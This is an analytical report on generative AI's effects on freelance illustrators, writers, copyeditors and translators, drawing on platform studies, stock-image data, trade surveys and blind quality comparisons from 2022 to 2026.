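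Findings on web development are mixed. Demirci and colleagues found that software and web posts fell by about a fifth in the same months in which Qiao and colleagues found web developers gaining. Later data point to a decline. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* cites a count of 2.2 million Upwork posts in which web and mobile development fell by 13% in 2025, translation by 20% and writing by 32%. These are year-on-year changes with no comparison group, so causes other than AI may account for some of them.

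### Upwork's own figures for 2025 and 2026

Employees of OpenAI and Upwork wrote the most recent analysis of job posts, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026). OpenAI sells the tool that the freelancers compete with. Upwork earns its money from freelance contracts, so it has a reason to show that demand for freelancers is changing rather than disappearing. Its marketing also emphasizes changing demand, and its *In-Demand Skills 2026* advertises 329% growth in a year in demand for AI video generation and editing.

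Chin and colleagues compared a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork. Content writing accounts for 14.5% of the conversations and 1.3% of the job posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Over the following year, content writing's share of all posts dropped from about 1.8% to 1.3%, almost a third. Professional and business writing lost about a fifth of its share in that year, and art and illustration about a tenth. Web development's share fell by almost two percentage points, the largest drop of any category.

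Chin and colleagues also tested whether this pattern is general. They divided 63 categories of work by how common each was in ChatGPT relative to Upwork. In 43 categories, the share of posts fell where ChatGPT use was relatively high or rose where it was relatively low. If there were no connection, about half would fit this pattern. The other 20 did not fit, and the researchers conclude that simple substitution explains only part of the change.

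Chin and colleagues mostly report shares of posts, not numbers, and a category's share can rise while its number of posts falls. They found that posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. If the total number of posts on Upwork had fallen by 20%, the number of video and animation posts would have risen by only 7%. They do not say how far the total fell. They also have no comparison group and present their results as descriptive, so the figures cannot show how much of the decline in writing work was due to AI.

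Clients offer 52% more for fixed-price projects that involve AI, such as building a chatbot or correcting AI output, than for other projects in the same category and month. The hourly rates they offer are only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts work about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects are larger. Most of them are also very different from the work writers and translators used to do, and the share of AI-related posts seeking AI-written content fell between 2023 and 2025.

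## Illustrators, 2022 to 2026

On freelance platforms, clients began commissioning less image work in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the platform studies mostly group illustration with graphic design, and many illustrators find work outside the platforms, through agents, publishers and repeat clients. The other evidence comes from two studies of online picture markets, which measure sales well but cover a small part of the trade, and from surveys, which cover more kinds of work but are much weaker evidence of what caused any changes.

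### From a brief to a prompt

Commissioning an original picture can take weeks. The client normally writes a brief, often with a moodboard, a collection of images that shows the style the client wants. The illustrator sends rough sketches, the client picks one and asks for changes, and the illustrator finishes the picture. The fee usually includes a license to use the picture in stated ways, such as on the cover of one edition.

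A client can type a description into an image generator and get several finished-looking pictures in seconds, often for no more than the price of a monthly subscription. The client can publish one instead of hiring an illustrator, or send one to an illustrator to use as a moodboard, copy or repair. In the second case, the illustrator still has a commission but makes fewer of the decisions.

SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) discusses the experience of British illustrators alongside the US Copyright Office's January 2025 conclusion that typing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the resulting picture. A publisher that puts a generated picture on a book may therefore be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. That risk matters much less for a picture used in a blog post for a week.

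### A stock-image marketplace that admitted AI images

Stock images are ready-made pictures that clients license instead of commissioning their own. A journalist writing about gas prices, for example, might license one of a woman filling up her car. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock marketplaces, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription, the marketplace charges the same price for every image, and the artist receives 33% of the net price each time someone licenses one.

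In December 2022 the marketplace began accepting AI-generated images if sellers labeled them. It excluded them from some markets, such as searches involving brand names, because of legal risks. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a market and used difference-in-differences to compare markets that opened to AI with those that stayed closed. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026) gives the latest estimates.

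| Change relative to markets closed to AI | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

For every 100 images an open market would otherwise have sold, it sold about 182. Artists working without AI sold 72 of these, and the other 110 were AI images. Because prices were fixed, these artists' income as a group must also have fallen by roughly 28%. Some of the 29% who disappeared from the count may have started using AI. The sellers include photographers as well as illustrators.

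Buyers benefited from having more images to choose from, and they bought far more. The quality measure predicts how well an image will sell, so it reflects buyers' tastes, not art directors' opinions. Human-made images also improved slightly on this measure, probably because the weakest sellers left.

Total sales grew as much as the Jevons paradox would suggest, but human sellers did not benefit, because in this case AI could do the whole job.

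The effect varied by subject. In the 2025 version of the study, human artists fared better in markets for pictures of people, where sellers need a signed release from the person shown, which is hard to supply for an AI-generated face. In the smallest markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI. In Goldberg's newer summary, human artists move toward less common kinds of pictures while AI images cluster together, but the earlier result suggests that an obscure subject alone offers little protection.

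The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. In the 2025 version, total sales rose by 39%, less than half the newer estimate, and the number of artists working without AI fell by 23%. The comparison could also overstate the loss if artists who left the open markets moved into the closed ones. But if clients bought fewer stock images in both kinds of market because they could make their own, the method subtracts that loss. The study therefore measures the effect of admitting AI images to the marketplace, not the full effect of image generators on its artists.

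### Cheaper anime commissions in China

Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, found a better outcome for artists on China's leading art-outsourcing platform. After an image generator specializing in anime, the Japanese animation style, was leaked, anime pictures became much cheaper to produce than pictures in other styles. They report that, compared with other styles, average prices for anime pictures fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%.

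These figures fit together if they are changes in logarithms, which add up (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). If they were ordinary percentages, a 64% fall in prices and a 121% rise in orders would have cut revenue by a fifth. On the logarithmic reading, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. That implies a demand elasticity of about 1.9, well above the break-even point of 1.

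Existing artists kept most of the market. They could use the generator, and their clients still came to them for a particular picture. On the stock marketplace, by contrast, anyone with a generator could sell beside the human artists. Zhang and colleagues do not establish how many hours the artists worked, so the extra revenue could have come from longer hours or much faster work. Their data also cover only the first year or so. Clients have since had time to learn to make such pictures themselves, and in Qiao and colleagues' model of freelancers, a tool that first helps a trade can later replace it.

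### Advertising, book covers and concept art

Nobody has counted lost commissions by type, and outside stock images the evidence on which kinds of work illustrators lost first is mostly testimony. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. Roughly a third said their bosses or clients encouraged the use of AI, a third said their bosses or clients discouraged it, and the rest reported neither.

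Encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers, who expected faster work. Freelancers' clients more often discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforced a ban on AI, while advertising clients were more lenient. Another said that art directors would blacklist an illustrator they caught using it. These few comments suggest, but don't establish, that illustrators lost advertising work to AI before they lost book work.

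Such a ban is hard to enforce on book covers. In November 2026 the publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after confirming that the art included AI-generated material, which the contracts with both the author and the artist prohibited, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI despite no-AI clauses* (2026). Two artists had raised concerns in Instagram comments. Andrews plans to ask for the project files of every commissioned painting.

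Concept artists, who design the characters and settings of games and films before production starts, often work for studios, so they face the pressure that Jiang and colleagues found among employees. One art director who also does concept art told them about being fired. There is little direct evidence about illustrations in newspapers and magazines. Journalists and bloggers buy stock images, so AI has probably taken some of the cheapest editorial work.

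### British surveys from 2024 to 2026

Since early 2024, British trade bodies have asked illustrators about lost work. The Society of Authors represents writers, translators and illustrators, while the Association of Illustrators represents only illustrators.

| Survey | Who answered | Illustrators who had lost work to AI | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 787 of 12,500 members, in all its professions | 26% | not reported |
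| Association of Illustrators, early 2025 | its members | 32% | £9,262 on average |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% | at least £2,500 for more than half of those who could estimate it |

Most of the 2026 details come from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of an article in the trade magazine The Bookseller. More than half of the British illustrators surveyed said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year, and 22% said it had fallen by more than half. About 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% had faced shorter deadlines.

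The rise from 32% to 46% overstates how fast conditions worsened for illustrators. The question, as the newspaper reports it, covers any work ever lost to AI, so anyone who lost a commission in 2023 still counts in 2026. Among the same people, the share could not fall, and it could rise even if clients were switching to AI at a steady or slowing rate.

The figures for financial losses do not show a trend either. Four in ten of those who could estimate their loss in 2026 put it at £5,000 or more, so the typical loss was between £2,500 and £5,000. The 2025 figure is higher, but it is an average, which a few very large losses can pull up, so the difference does not mean that losses have shrunk.

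Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60% had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. For the overall figure to be 46%, about 42% of respondents must have placed themselves in such a group. A change in that share since 2025 could account for some of the rise from that year's 32%, but not all of it, since even the less affected group is above 32%.

### Who answers, and why

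The Association of Illustrators distributed its 2026 survey through an open link and asked people to pass it on, so the response rate is unknown. The invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, says the association will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. It also mentions reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in briefs before the questions begin, which may have prompted people to remember such cases. The association asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but the usual bias toward people who have lost work probably remained.

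A survey of photographers shows how much uncertainty nonresponse can leave. About 600 of the estimated 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered its January 2026 survey, and 58% of them had lost work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. The share among all members would be about 12% if none of the other 2,400 had lost work to AI, and 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range.

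The share was also 58% in 2025, while the average reported loss rose by 142% to £34,900, according to PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*. The average seems to come from very few people. PetaPixel gives the total loss as £1,012 million and also as $1.4 million, so it must mean £1.012 million. Dividing that by £34,900 gives 29 photographers, out of roughly 350 who had lost work. With so few answers, two or three large losses could produce most of the increase, so it may not mean that losses grew for most photographers affected. The respondents' income also rose by 10% over the year, so losing commissions to AI did not necessarily leave a photographer poorer.

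Jiang and colleagues solved one of these problems by checking that respondents recruited online were artists, for example through their portfolios. But they recruited largely through the first author's social networks and told people that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge probably attracted those with strong and negative views. Of the 378 artists, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work. A few months later the stock-asset company Envato surveyed 1,033 creative workers and found that 58% used AI every day (May, 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). Neither group represents the whole profession, since Envato sells to people who assemble designs from ready-made parts and Jiang and colleagues reached people who draw.

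A weak market could also produce many of the same answers. If a magazine cuts its art budget, cancels an illustration and runs a free AI picture instead, the illustrator would truthfully report losing the job to AI, even though the magazine might have run no picture at all without AI. The Association of Illustrators itself warns against blaming AI alone and points to the poor economy and years of squeezed creative budgets. Illustrators' answers can also understate losses to AI, when an illustrator never learns that a client has switched to it.

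None of these surveys has a comparison group of similar workers whom AI could not replace. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 54% of artists said AI had reduced their income, but they were judging the cause themselves. Gallup reports a study of US national data that found little sign of a broad fall in artists' earnings. However, the study measured exposure to language models, which is a poor guide to how image generators affect illustrators.

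It is safe to conclude that a substantial number of British illustrators have lost at least one commission to AI, and that some have lost thousands of pounds a year. The fall in posts for image work on freelance platforms and the stock-image study support this, because neither depends on who chose to answer a questionnaire. The surveys do not establish that AI has taken work from 46% of all illustrators, or that it caused most of the fall in their incomes.

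### What illustrators charge

Since most illustrators work freelance, their fees could fall before their numbers do, as happened with the hand-loom weavers. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) reports a July survey of 380 illustrators, 139 of them in Britain. The median British day rate was £350, both in and outside London, based on only 88 usable answers. At that rate, the average loss reported in 2025 equals about 26 days of work.

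Day rates are a poor measure of price cuts, however. Of the 323 illustrators who explained how they price their work, 163 charged a fee per project and only 40 a day rate. A client can pay less for the same picture by lowering the project fee, without any change to the illustrator's official day rate. Only 21% said outright that they felt fairly paid, but Cowan has no figure from before image generators, so low pay may predate them. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* describes agents and artists who nevertheless prospered in 2025 because clients wanted pictures that looked handmade.

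### Copying and redrawing AI images

In the 2026 Association of Illustrators survey, 62% of respondents had received AI-generated images in a brief or moodboard, and clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists were among them. Jiang and colleagues also heard from artists who never use image generators but have to work from images their clients generated. By December 2026 the practice was being called "human washing", as in TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*.

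This resembles post-editing in translation. The AI image already fixes the composition, the lighting and often the style, choices that make up much of an illustrator's skilled work. By Autor and Thompson's theory, losing them should lower the price of the job. Nobody has published rates for redrawing that would show whether this has happened. The 36% also includes people who did it once as well as those who do it every week.

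A client may still have good reasons to pay for a redrawing, since a person can fix errors that the client cannot get the generator to correct, and a redrawn picture may be easier to protect by copyright or to present as handmade. If clients pay the usual fee, the illustrator loses creative control but not income.

Some employers have changed what illustrators do. SmarterArticles describes a case first reported by The Straits Times, in which a Malaysian publisher hired Ain Moses, 25, as an illustrator, then assigned Moses to type AI prompts and tidy up the results. Moses called the job "prompt editor". Moses's official title and contract stayed the same, so employment statistics would still have counted Moses as an illustrator. Moses resigned after an Instagram post about the job drew about seven million views and brought in drawing commissions.

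## Writers and copyeditors, 2022 to 2026

Writers sell to a wider range of buyers than illustrators or translators do. Software companies buy blog posts, manufacturers buy manuals, and publishers buy novels. AI has affected these markets to very different degrees. On freelance platforms, job posts for company web pages fell by more than half relative to unaffected work, while job posts for fiction did not clearly fall. Platform data cover mostly short jobs for businesses, so the evidence on other kinds of writing comes from surveys and individual accounts.

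### What freelance writers report

*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) surveyed 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors for Gotham Ghostwriters, an American agency that finds ghostwriters for clients. It asked the 806 professionals who worked freelance or in an agency of ten people or fewer, "How has AI changed demand for your work as a writing professional?" About 45% said it had reduced demand, 6% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. On income, 40% reported a fall and 7% a rise.

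As in the illustrators' surveys, respondents judged the cause themselves, and someone who had lost one client out of twenty could give the same answer as someone who had lost them all. Gotham ran the survey again in 2026 but won't publish the results until early 2027, so the published results can't yet show a trend.

The answers varied with how much the writers used AI. Bernoff counted people as advanced users if they used it daily and for at least six kinds of task a week.

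| Use of AI | Demand fell | Demand rose | Income fell | Income rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 35% | 21% | 31% | 25% |
| Basic | 42% | 7% | 36% | 8% |
| Occasional | 48% | 3% | 42% | 6% |
| Rarely or never | 47% | 2% | 44% | 1% |

Bernoff concludes that writers should use AI more, but even the advanced users reported losses more often than gains. Advanced users had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers, though some of that gap probably reflects the kind of work they do. About a quarter of content marketing writers were advanced users, compared with 6% of journalists and 2% of copyeditors. Writers who were already doing well may also have had more freedom to experiment with AI.

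Among respondents employed by larger companies and agencies, 10% said their organization had laid off writers because it expected AI to make the remaining writers more productive. That is probably too low, because writers who lost their jobs this way and now freelance would not have answered this question. The survey also found that 43% of writing professionals personally knew someone who had lost a job to AI, but this is hard to use as a measure of job losses because many respondents may know the same person.

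### Marketing copy and web content

Copywriters write advertisements, product descriptions and other text for businesses, and the evidence of lost work is strongest for them. The platform studies left open whether a slump in marketing, rather than AI, had reduced demand for blogs and web pages. Russian data offer some evidence against a slump. Ионина (2026), in *Злоба пера*, reports a study by the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, which found that freelance work on texts shrank while marketing and programming saw no comparable fall. A marketing slump should have reduced both text and marketing work. Russia's economy has been unusual since 2022, though, so the finding may not carry over to other countries.

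The British copywriters' network ProCopywriters surveyed 573 people in February 2026. Its *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) puts the median freelance day rate at £440, up 10% in two years. But freelancers' median income was £33,000, compared with £48,000 for in-house copywriters. At £440 a day, it takes 75 paid days to earn £33,000, so a rising day rate is weak evidence of how much work there is. The 75-day figure is rough because many freelancers work part-time or charge by the project, and there is no earlier figure to show whether the number of paid days has fallen.

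Only 5% of in-house copywriters were considering going freelance, which ProCopywriters describes as a sharp drop from earlier surveys. This suggests that people who know the market well think it has worsened, though late payment and other long-standing problems also put them off. Clients, colleagues or employers required 35% of respondents to use AI, almost twice the share a year earlier.

Companies can also cut writing work without dismissing a writer. The Content Marketing Institute, an American trade organization, surveyed more than 600 marketers in 2026 and found that only 11% of organizations had replaced workers with AI. But 76% of the marketers were doing the work of more than one job, as companies shrank teams through layoffs, slow hiring and leaving vacancies unfilled. Tight budgets would produce the same pattern, so the survey doesn't show how much of the shrinkage is due to AI.

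The most detailed accounts come from *AI Killed My Job*, a series of personal stories collected by the technology journalist Brian Merchant. In December 2025 Merchant published the stories of 12 copywriters, and AI had devastated all of their careers, according to Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*. One had hoped to employ other people one day but ended up editing AI text. A series with that title attracts people whom AI has harmed, so the accounts help explain how copywriters lose work but can't show how common this is.

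### Journalism, technical writing and student essays

Journalists are gloomy about AI, but there is little direct evidence that it has taken their work. In the Gotham survey, 77% of journalists expected opportunities for writers to shrink within five years, compared with 73% of all writing professionals. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* covers a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists, a far better sample than most trade surveys have. However, the researchers asked mainly about how journalists use AI and what they think of it.

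In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) counts more than 200,000 American jobs lost in four years across the creative industries, a fall comparable to those of the 2001 and 2008 recessions. Politano thinks it is extremely difficult to prove how many of these losses AI caused, partly because media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of it. Newspapers had also been cutting staff for two decades before ChatGPT, as advertising moved to the internet.

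Technical writers, who produce manuals and software documentation, were the least pessimistic group in the Gotham survey, though 59% expected fewer opportunities. Only 52% used AI at least sometimes, one of the lowest shares in the survey, but 19% were advanced users, and only content marketing writers had a higher share. Bernoff did not publish figures for lost work by occupation, so the published results include technical writers' expectations but not how much work they had lost.

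The trade in student essays is largely hidden because universities treat buying an essay as cheating. It should be one of the markets most exposed to AI, since students can get a passable essay free, but there is little direct evidence of lost orders. One Bangladeshi freelancer even told an interviewer in 2025 that he had moved into academic writing because AI had taken much of the basic work in graphic design.

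### Ghostwriters and novelists

A book ghostwriter typically interviews the client for many hours and turns the conversations into a book under the client's name. In *How ghostwriters use AI*, Bernoff looked separately at the 115 people in the Gotham survey who mainly ghostwrite books and found them less threatened by AI than other writers. But 71% of them still expected opportunities to shrink, so the difference is small on at least one measure. Gotham makes its money from ghostwriting, so it has an interest in optimism about the trade.

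In a survey of 269 ghostwriters reported by Publishers Weekly in *Ghostwriter Survey Finds Manuscripts Fetch High Fees*, a quarter had charged at least $100,000 for their last nonfiction manuscript. Half had charged $10,000 to $20,000 for a book proposal, the shorter document authors use to interest publishers. One ghostwriter told Bernoff that clients can now generate a proposal without paying a writer $10,000. If so, ghostwriters would lose the smaller jobs first, but this is one person's opinion.

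Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing between February and May 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to lower their future income. In the same survey, 39% said AI had already lowered their income, which is better evidence than the predictions because it describes something that had happened.

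But much of that 39% may reflect income lost from work other than novels. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, and Collett says most need other income, such as freelance copywriting or translation, which is "rapidly drying up due to generative AI". A novelist who lost a copywriting client would report a fall in income even if their book sales held steady. To that extent, the survey counts the damage to marketing copy a second time.

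Some novelists reported direct competition, including books on Amazon under their names that they had not written. About two thirds of the 332 respondents thought romance authors were "extremely threatened", and about 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers. These judgments are forecasts by people in the industry, and the survey has no sales figures to test them against.

*AI has taken my job* (Bagwell, 2026), a column for *The Spectator*, describes a clear case of replacement in magazine fiction. Bagwell had published more than 300 short stories in British women's magazines over 15 years when an editor wrote that the in-house team would use AI tools to compile future editions. Stories for these magazines are short and follow familiar patterns, and the publisher owns the outlet and can change suppliers overnight. One writer's experience cannot show whether other magazines have done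 the same.

### From sixty writers to one editor

Writers who keep their jobs also do different work now. Clients generate a draft and pay someone to correct it instead of commissioning a text. *AI took their jobs*, a 2024 BBC article by Germain, follows a man it calls Benjamin Miller through each stage of this change. Miller led a team that wrote blog posts and articles to promote a company that sells data.

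| Stage | Outline | Draft | Editing | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Writers | Writers | Miller and other editors | More than 60 |
| AI outlines | AI, from a manager's headline | Writers | Miller | Not reported |
| AI drafts | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Miller and a few others | A few |
| By 2024 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Miller | 1 |
| After April 5, 2024 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Nobody from the team | 0 |

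The change took little more than a year. Miller had a few months to adjust to the outlines before ChatGPT began writing the articles and the company dismissed most of the team. He found that the drafts needed more editing than his writers' work had, but always the same kind, such as cutting stiff or overexcited phrases. He called the work repetitive and boring.

Miller soon found work at Undetectable AI, which sells software that makes AI writing harder to recognize. The story relies on his own account, since Germain agreed not to name him or his former employer. But it fits the platform data, in which work fell most for short, routine web content.

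### What correcting a draft pays

Catrina Cowart, a copywriter in Kentucky, told Germain that job platforms pay at most about 10 cents a word for writing this kind of text but only 1 to 5 cents for correcting an AI draft. A 1,000-word article would therefore earn its writer up to $100 and its corrector $10 to $50. A writer who takes four hours earns up to $25 an hour. To match that, the corrector has to finish in two hours at 5 cents a word, or in 24 minutes at 1 cent.

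Cowart said that correcting often takes longer than writing from scratch, because the program invents small details in passing remarks and someone has to check each one. If correcting a piece takes four hours, the corrector earns between $2.50 and $12.50 an hour. This is one copywriter's estimate from 2024, and it compares the top writing rate with the ordinary rate for corrections. Models have improved a lot since then, so a draft now probably takes less time to fix. As with the post-editing of translations, the worker gains only if the client doesn't cut the rate further.

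Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this is happening to freelancers generally. Rajpal bases the argument on an ongoing interview study and does not say how many people took part. Freelancers in the study report that clients now use AI themselves for routine work, then notice that the result sounds machine-written and pay someone a lower rate to fix it.

Rajpal expects the harm to build up in steps. Freelancers learn mostly by doing paid work, so a writer who spends the day correcting a program's errors gets less practice at writing. Clients think almost anyone can make corrections, so they pay less for them. Meanwhile the programs improve until their output no longer needs correcting, and the writer is out of practice and has learned no other trade. In Miller's job, this last step took only months.

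The argument is weakest on how soon clients will stop wanting a person to check the text. Ahrefs, which sells software for search-engine marketing, surveyed about 300 marketers in 2026. Only 7% of those who used AI published mostly unedited AI text, and only 3% of the marketers trusted such text without human review (Rijo, 2026, *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content*). So most companies still want a person to check the text, but the marketer who typed the prompt can do that, and then the company hires nobody else to correct it.

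Writers who use AI themselves are in a better position. Of the professionals in the Gotham survey who used AI, 63% sometimes had it generate text that they then edited. ProCopywriters' *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026) reports that nearly three in ten pieces of finished copy sent to clients contain AI-generated material. A copywriter who charges the usual fee keeps the time saved, as a translator does, at least until clients learn how long the piece took.

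### Faster work and lower prices in Bangladesh

In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) looked at what happens once clients do learn, interviewing 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, between May and August 2025. Nine mainly did marketing or writing, nine developed software, and eleven were designers or made media. Twenty-one said they used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen said both.

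One interviewee, whom Hasan calls Sajjad Hossain, described an informal rule among freelancers he knew that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. By 2025 people were charging $1 to $3. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he said. At $2 a logo, a designer needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same amount as at $5. AI makes it easy to produce that many logos, but designers still have to find the clients.

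Clients can also cite AI to bargain for lower rates without using it to do the work. Israt Jahan, who does search-engine and social-media marketing, said that clients offered her less, telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." The offers were lower whether or not this was true, so AI can lower pay even for tasks it does badly. Exposure scores would not capture this effect.

Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up with the others, but when everyone has it, including the clients, the price falls to match the shorter working time. Eleven of the sixteen who saw AI replacing work thought it mainly threatened someone else, such as beginners, people doing simpler tasks or people in other fields.

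The bind is plausible, since competition usually lowers the price of work that has become quicker to do. But the interviews support it only weakly. Only three people described pressure on prices directly, and none said that using AI had lowered their own rates. Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva. Hasan recruited through personal contacts and Facebook groups, and calls the idea a proposition for others to test. Platform studies, which cover far more jobs, have found no clear collapse in the budgets clients offer.

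### What copyeditors do

A copyeditor works on a text after its author and main editor have settled what it should contain. Besides correcting grammar and spelling, the copyeditor checks names, dates and sums, and makes sure that a character who is 34 in one chapter is not 31 in a later one. The copyeditor also applies the publisher's house style, a set of rules on matters such as hyphens, numbers and capital letters, and keeps a list of decisions so that the whole book is consistent. If a sentence could mean two things, the copyeditor asks the author instead of guessing.

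Software has done part of copyeditors' work since spelling checkers became common in the 1980s. A spelling checker finds "teh" but misses "form" where the writer meant "from", so it took over the simplest corrections and left those that depend on meaning. Employers' cost-cutting did more damage to staff jobs. Book publishers moved much of their copyediting to freelancers, and some sent it to companies in India. The *Orange County Register*, a California newspaper, tried sending some of its stories there in 2008. The *New York Times* closed its separate copy desk in 2017. Copyeditors were losing staff jobs well before ChatGPT, and any further fall since 2022 may partly continue that decline.

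### Whether AI takes copyediting work or creates it

There is less evidence on copyeditors since 2022 than on writers, translators or illustrators. The illustrators' association has published a count of members who have lost work to AI, but the main copyeditors' associations appear not to have. These are Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading and, in the United States, the Editorial Freelancers Association and ACES, the Society for Editing. The Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd), which covers Australia and New Zealand, is running a survey and working with the University of Melbourne to compare AI and human editing, according to IPEd's *AI Working Party progressing research and guidance*. Neither project has produced results yet.

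Only 33% of copyeditors in the Gotham survey used AI at least sometimes, the lowest share of any group. This is weak evidence of how much their clients use it, since clients can paste a text into a chatbot and ask for corrections without telling anyone. One copyeditor who works in Hollywood and publishing told Bernoff that AI had already destroyed many careers there. Others complained that its writing is bland or unreliable.

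Teutloff and colleagues found no clear fall in job posts for editing. This is the best measurement available, but it is three years old. Chatbots have since become much better at following a style guide and checking a long manuscript for contradictions, so copyeditors may have lost work that the study could not measure.

AI also creates text that somebody has to check, and a copyeditor is the obvious person to hire. The rates that look bad to a copywriter would look more normal to a copyeditor. The Editorial Freelancers Association's guide has put ordinary copyediting at roughly 2 to 4 cents a word, within Cowart's range of 1 to 5 cents for correcting AI drafts. But Cowart said the AI drafts often need a deep, developmental edit, which involves reorganizing the text as well as polishing it and normally costs more. Queries to the author are also less useful when the author did not write the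 text and cannot explain what a sentence was meant to mean.

Copyeditors also compete with writers for these jobs. The people who corrected ChatGPT's drafts at Miller's company were the remaining members of its writing team, and Cowart is a copywriter. Writers who have lost commissions can take up editing quickly. Even if AI increases the amount of editing, much of it may go to displaced writers, whose arrival will tend to hold down copyeditors' rates.

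## Why work that professionals judge worse still replaces them

Translators complain that fluent machine drafts hide mistakes, copywriters complain that chatbots invent details, and illustrators receive flawed AI pictures to redraw. Many clients have switched to the software anyway. Either the machine work is better than these workers believe, or something about how clients buy makes poor work acceptable. Blind comparisons help settle which is true, because the judges do not know whether a person or a program produced the work.

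### Single sentences and whole articles

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual judges rated the translations one sentence at a time, and the average ratings for the system and the professionals did not differ significantly.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators as judges. On single sentences, the translators judged the machine's version more accurate at least as often as the human one. On whole articles, they preferred the human version in 52% of comparisons and the machine's in 37%, and called the rest ties. A sentence can be correct by itself but wrong in its article, for example if the machine translates a company's name in two different ways.

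Antonio Toral and colleagues found another flaw in Microsoft's test. Half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier for the machine to translate because translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose.

Today's systems translate whole documents, so the 2018 results no longer apply to them. But the results of later tests also depend on who judges the translations and how much of the text they read.

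### Literary translation and fiction

In 2025 Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared published literary translations with the output of nine machine systems in four language pairs. Student judges who marked errors using the translation industry's standard scheme rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine's. But when judges picked the best and worst of several versions, they chose the human translation as the best 80% to 100% of the time. An error count doesn't penalize a translation for being correct but flat, and the researchers found that even the newest language models translated more literally than people did.

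Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a similar test on fiction. They asked three chatbots and writers with graduate training to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers preferred the human passage 83% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. After that, the trained writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The fine-tuning had removed clichés and other habits that make chatbot writing recognizable. Ordinary readers had no consistent preference for human writing even before the fine-tuning.

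The test used passages of only 450 words, so it cannot show whether the model could keep a plot and its characters consistent for a whole novel. Microsoft's test likewise could not show whether its system could handle a whole article. Imitating an established author is also easier than developing a new style.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two other tests cover commercial work. In one, *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared models from OpenAI and other companies with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including editors and journalists but not translators or illustrators. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled results, usually taking over an hour for each comparison.

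Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as animations, floor plans, logos and reports. Three evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a professional needed | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
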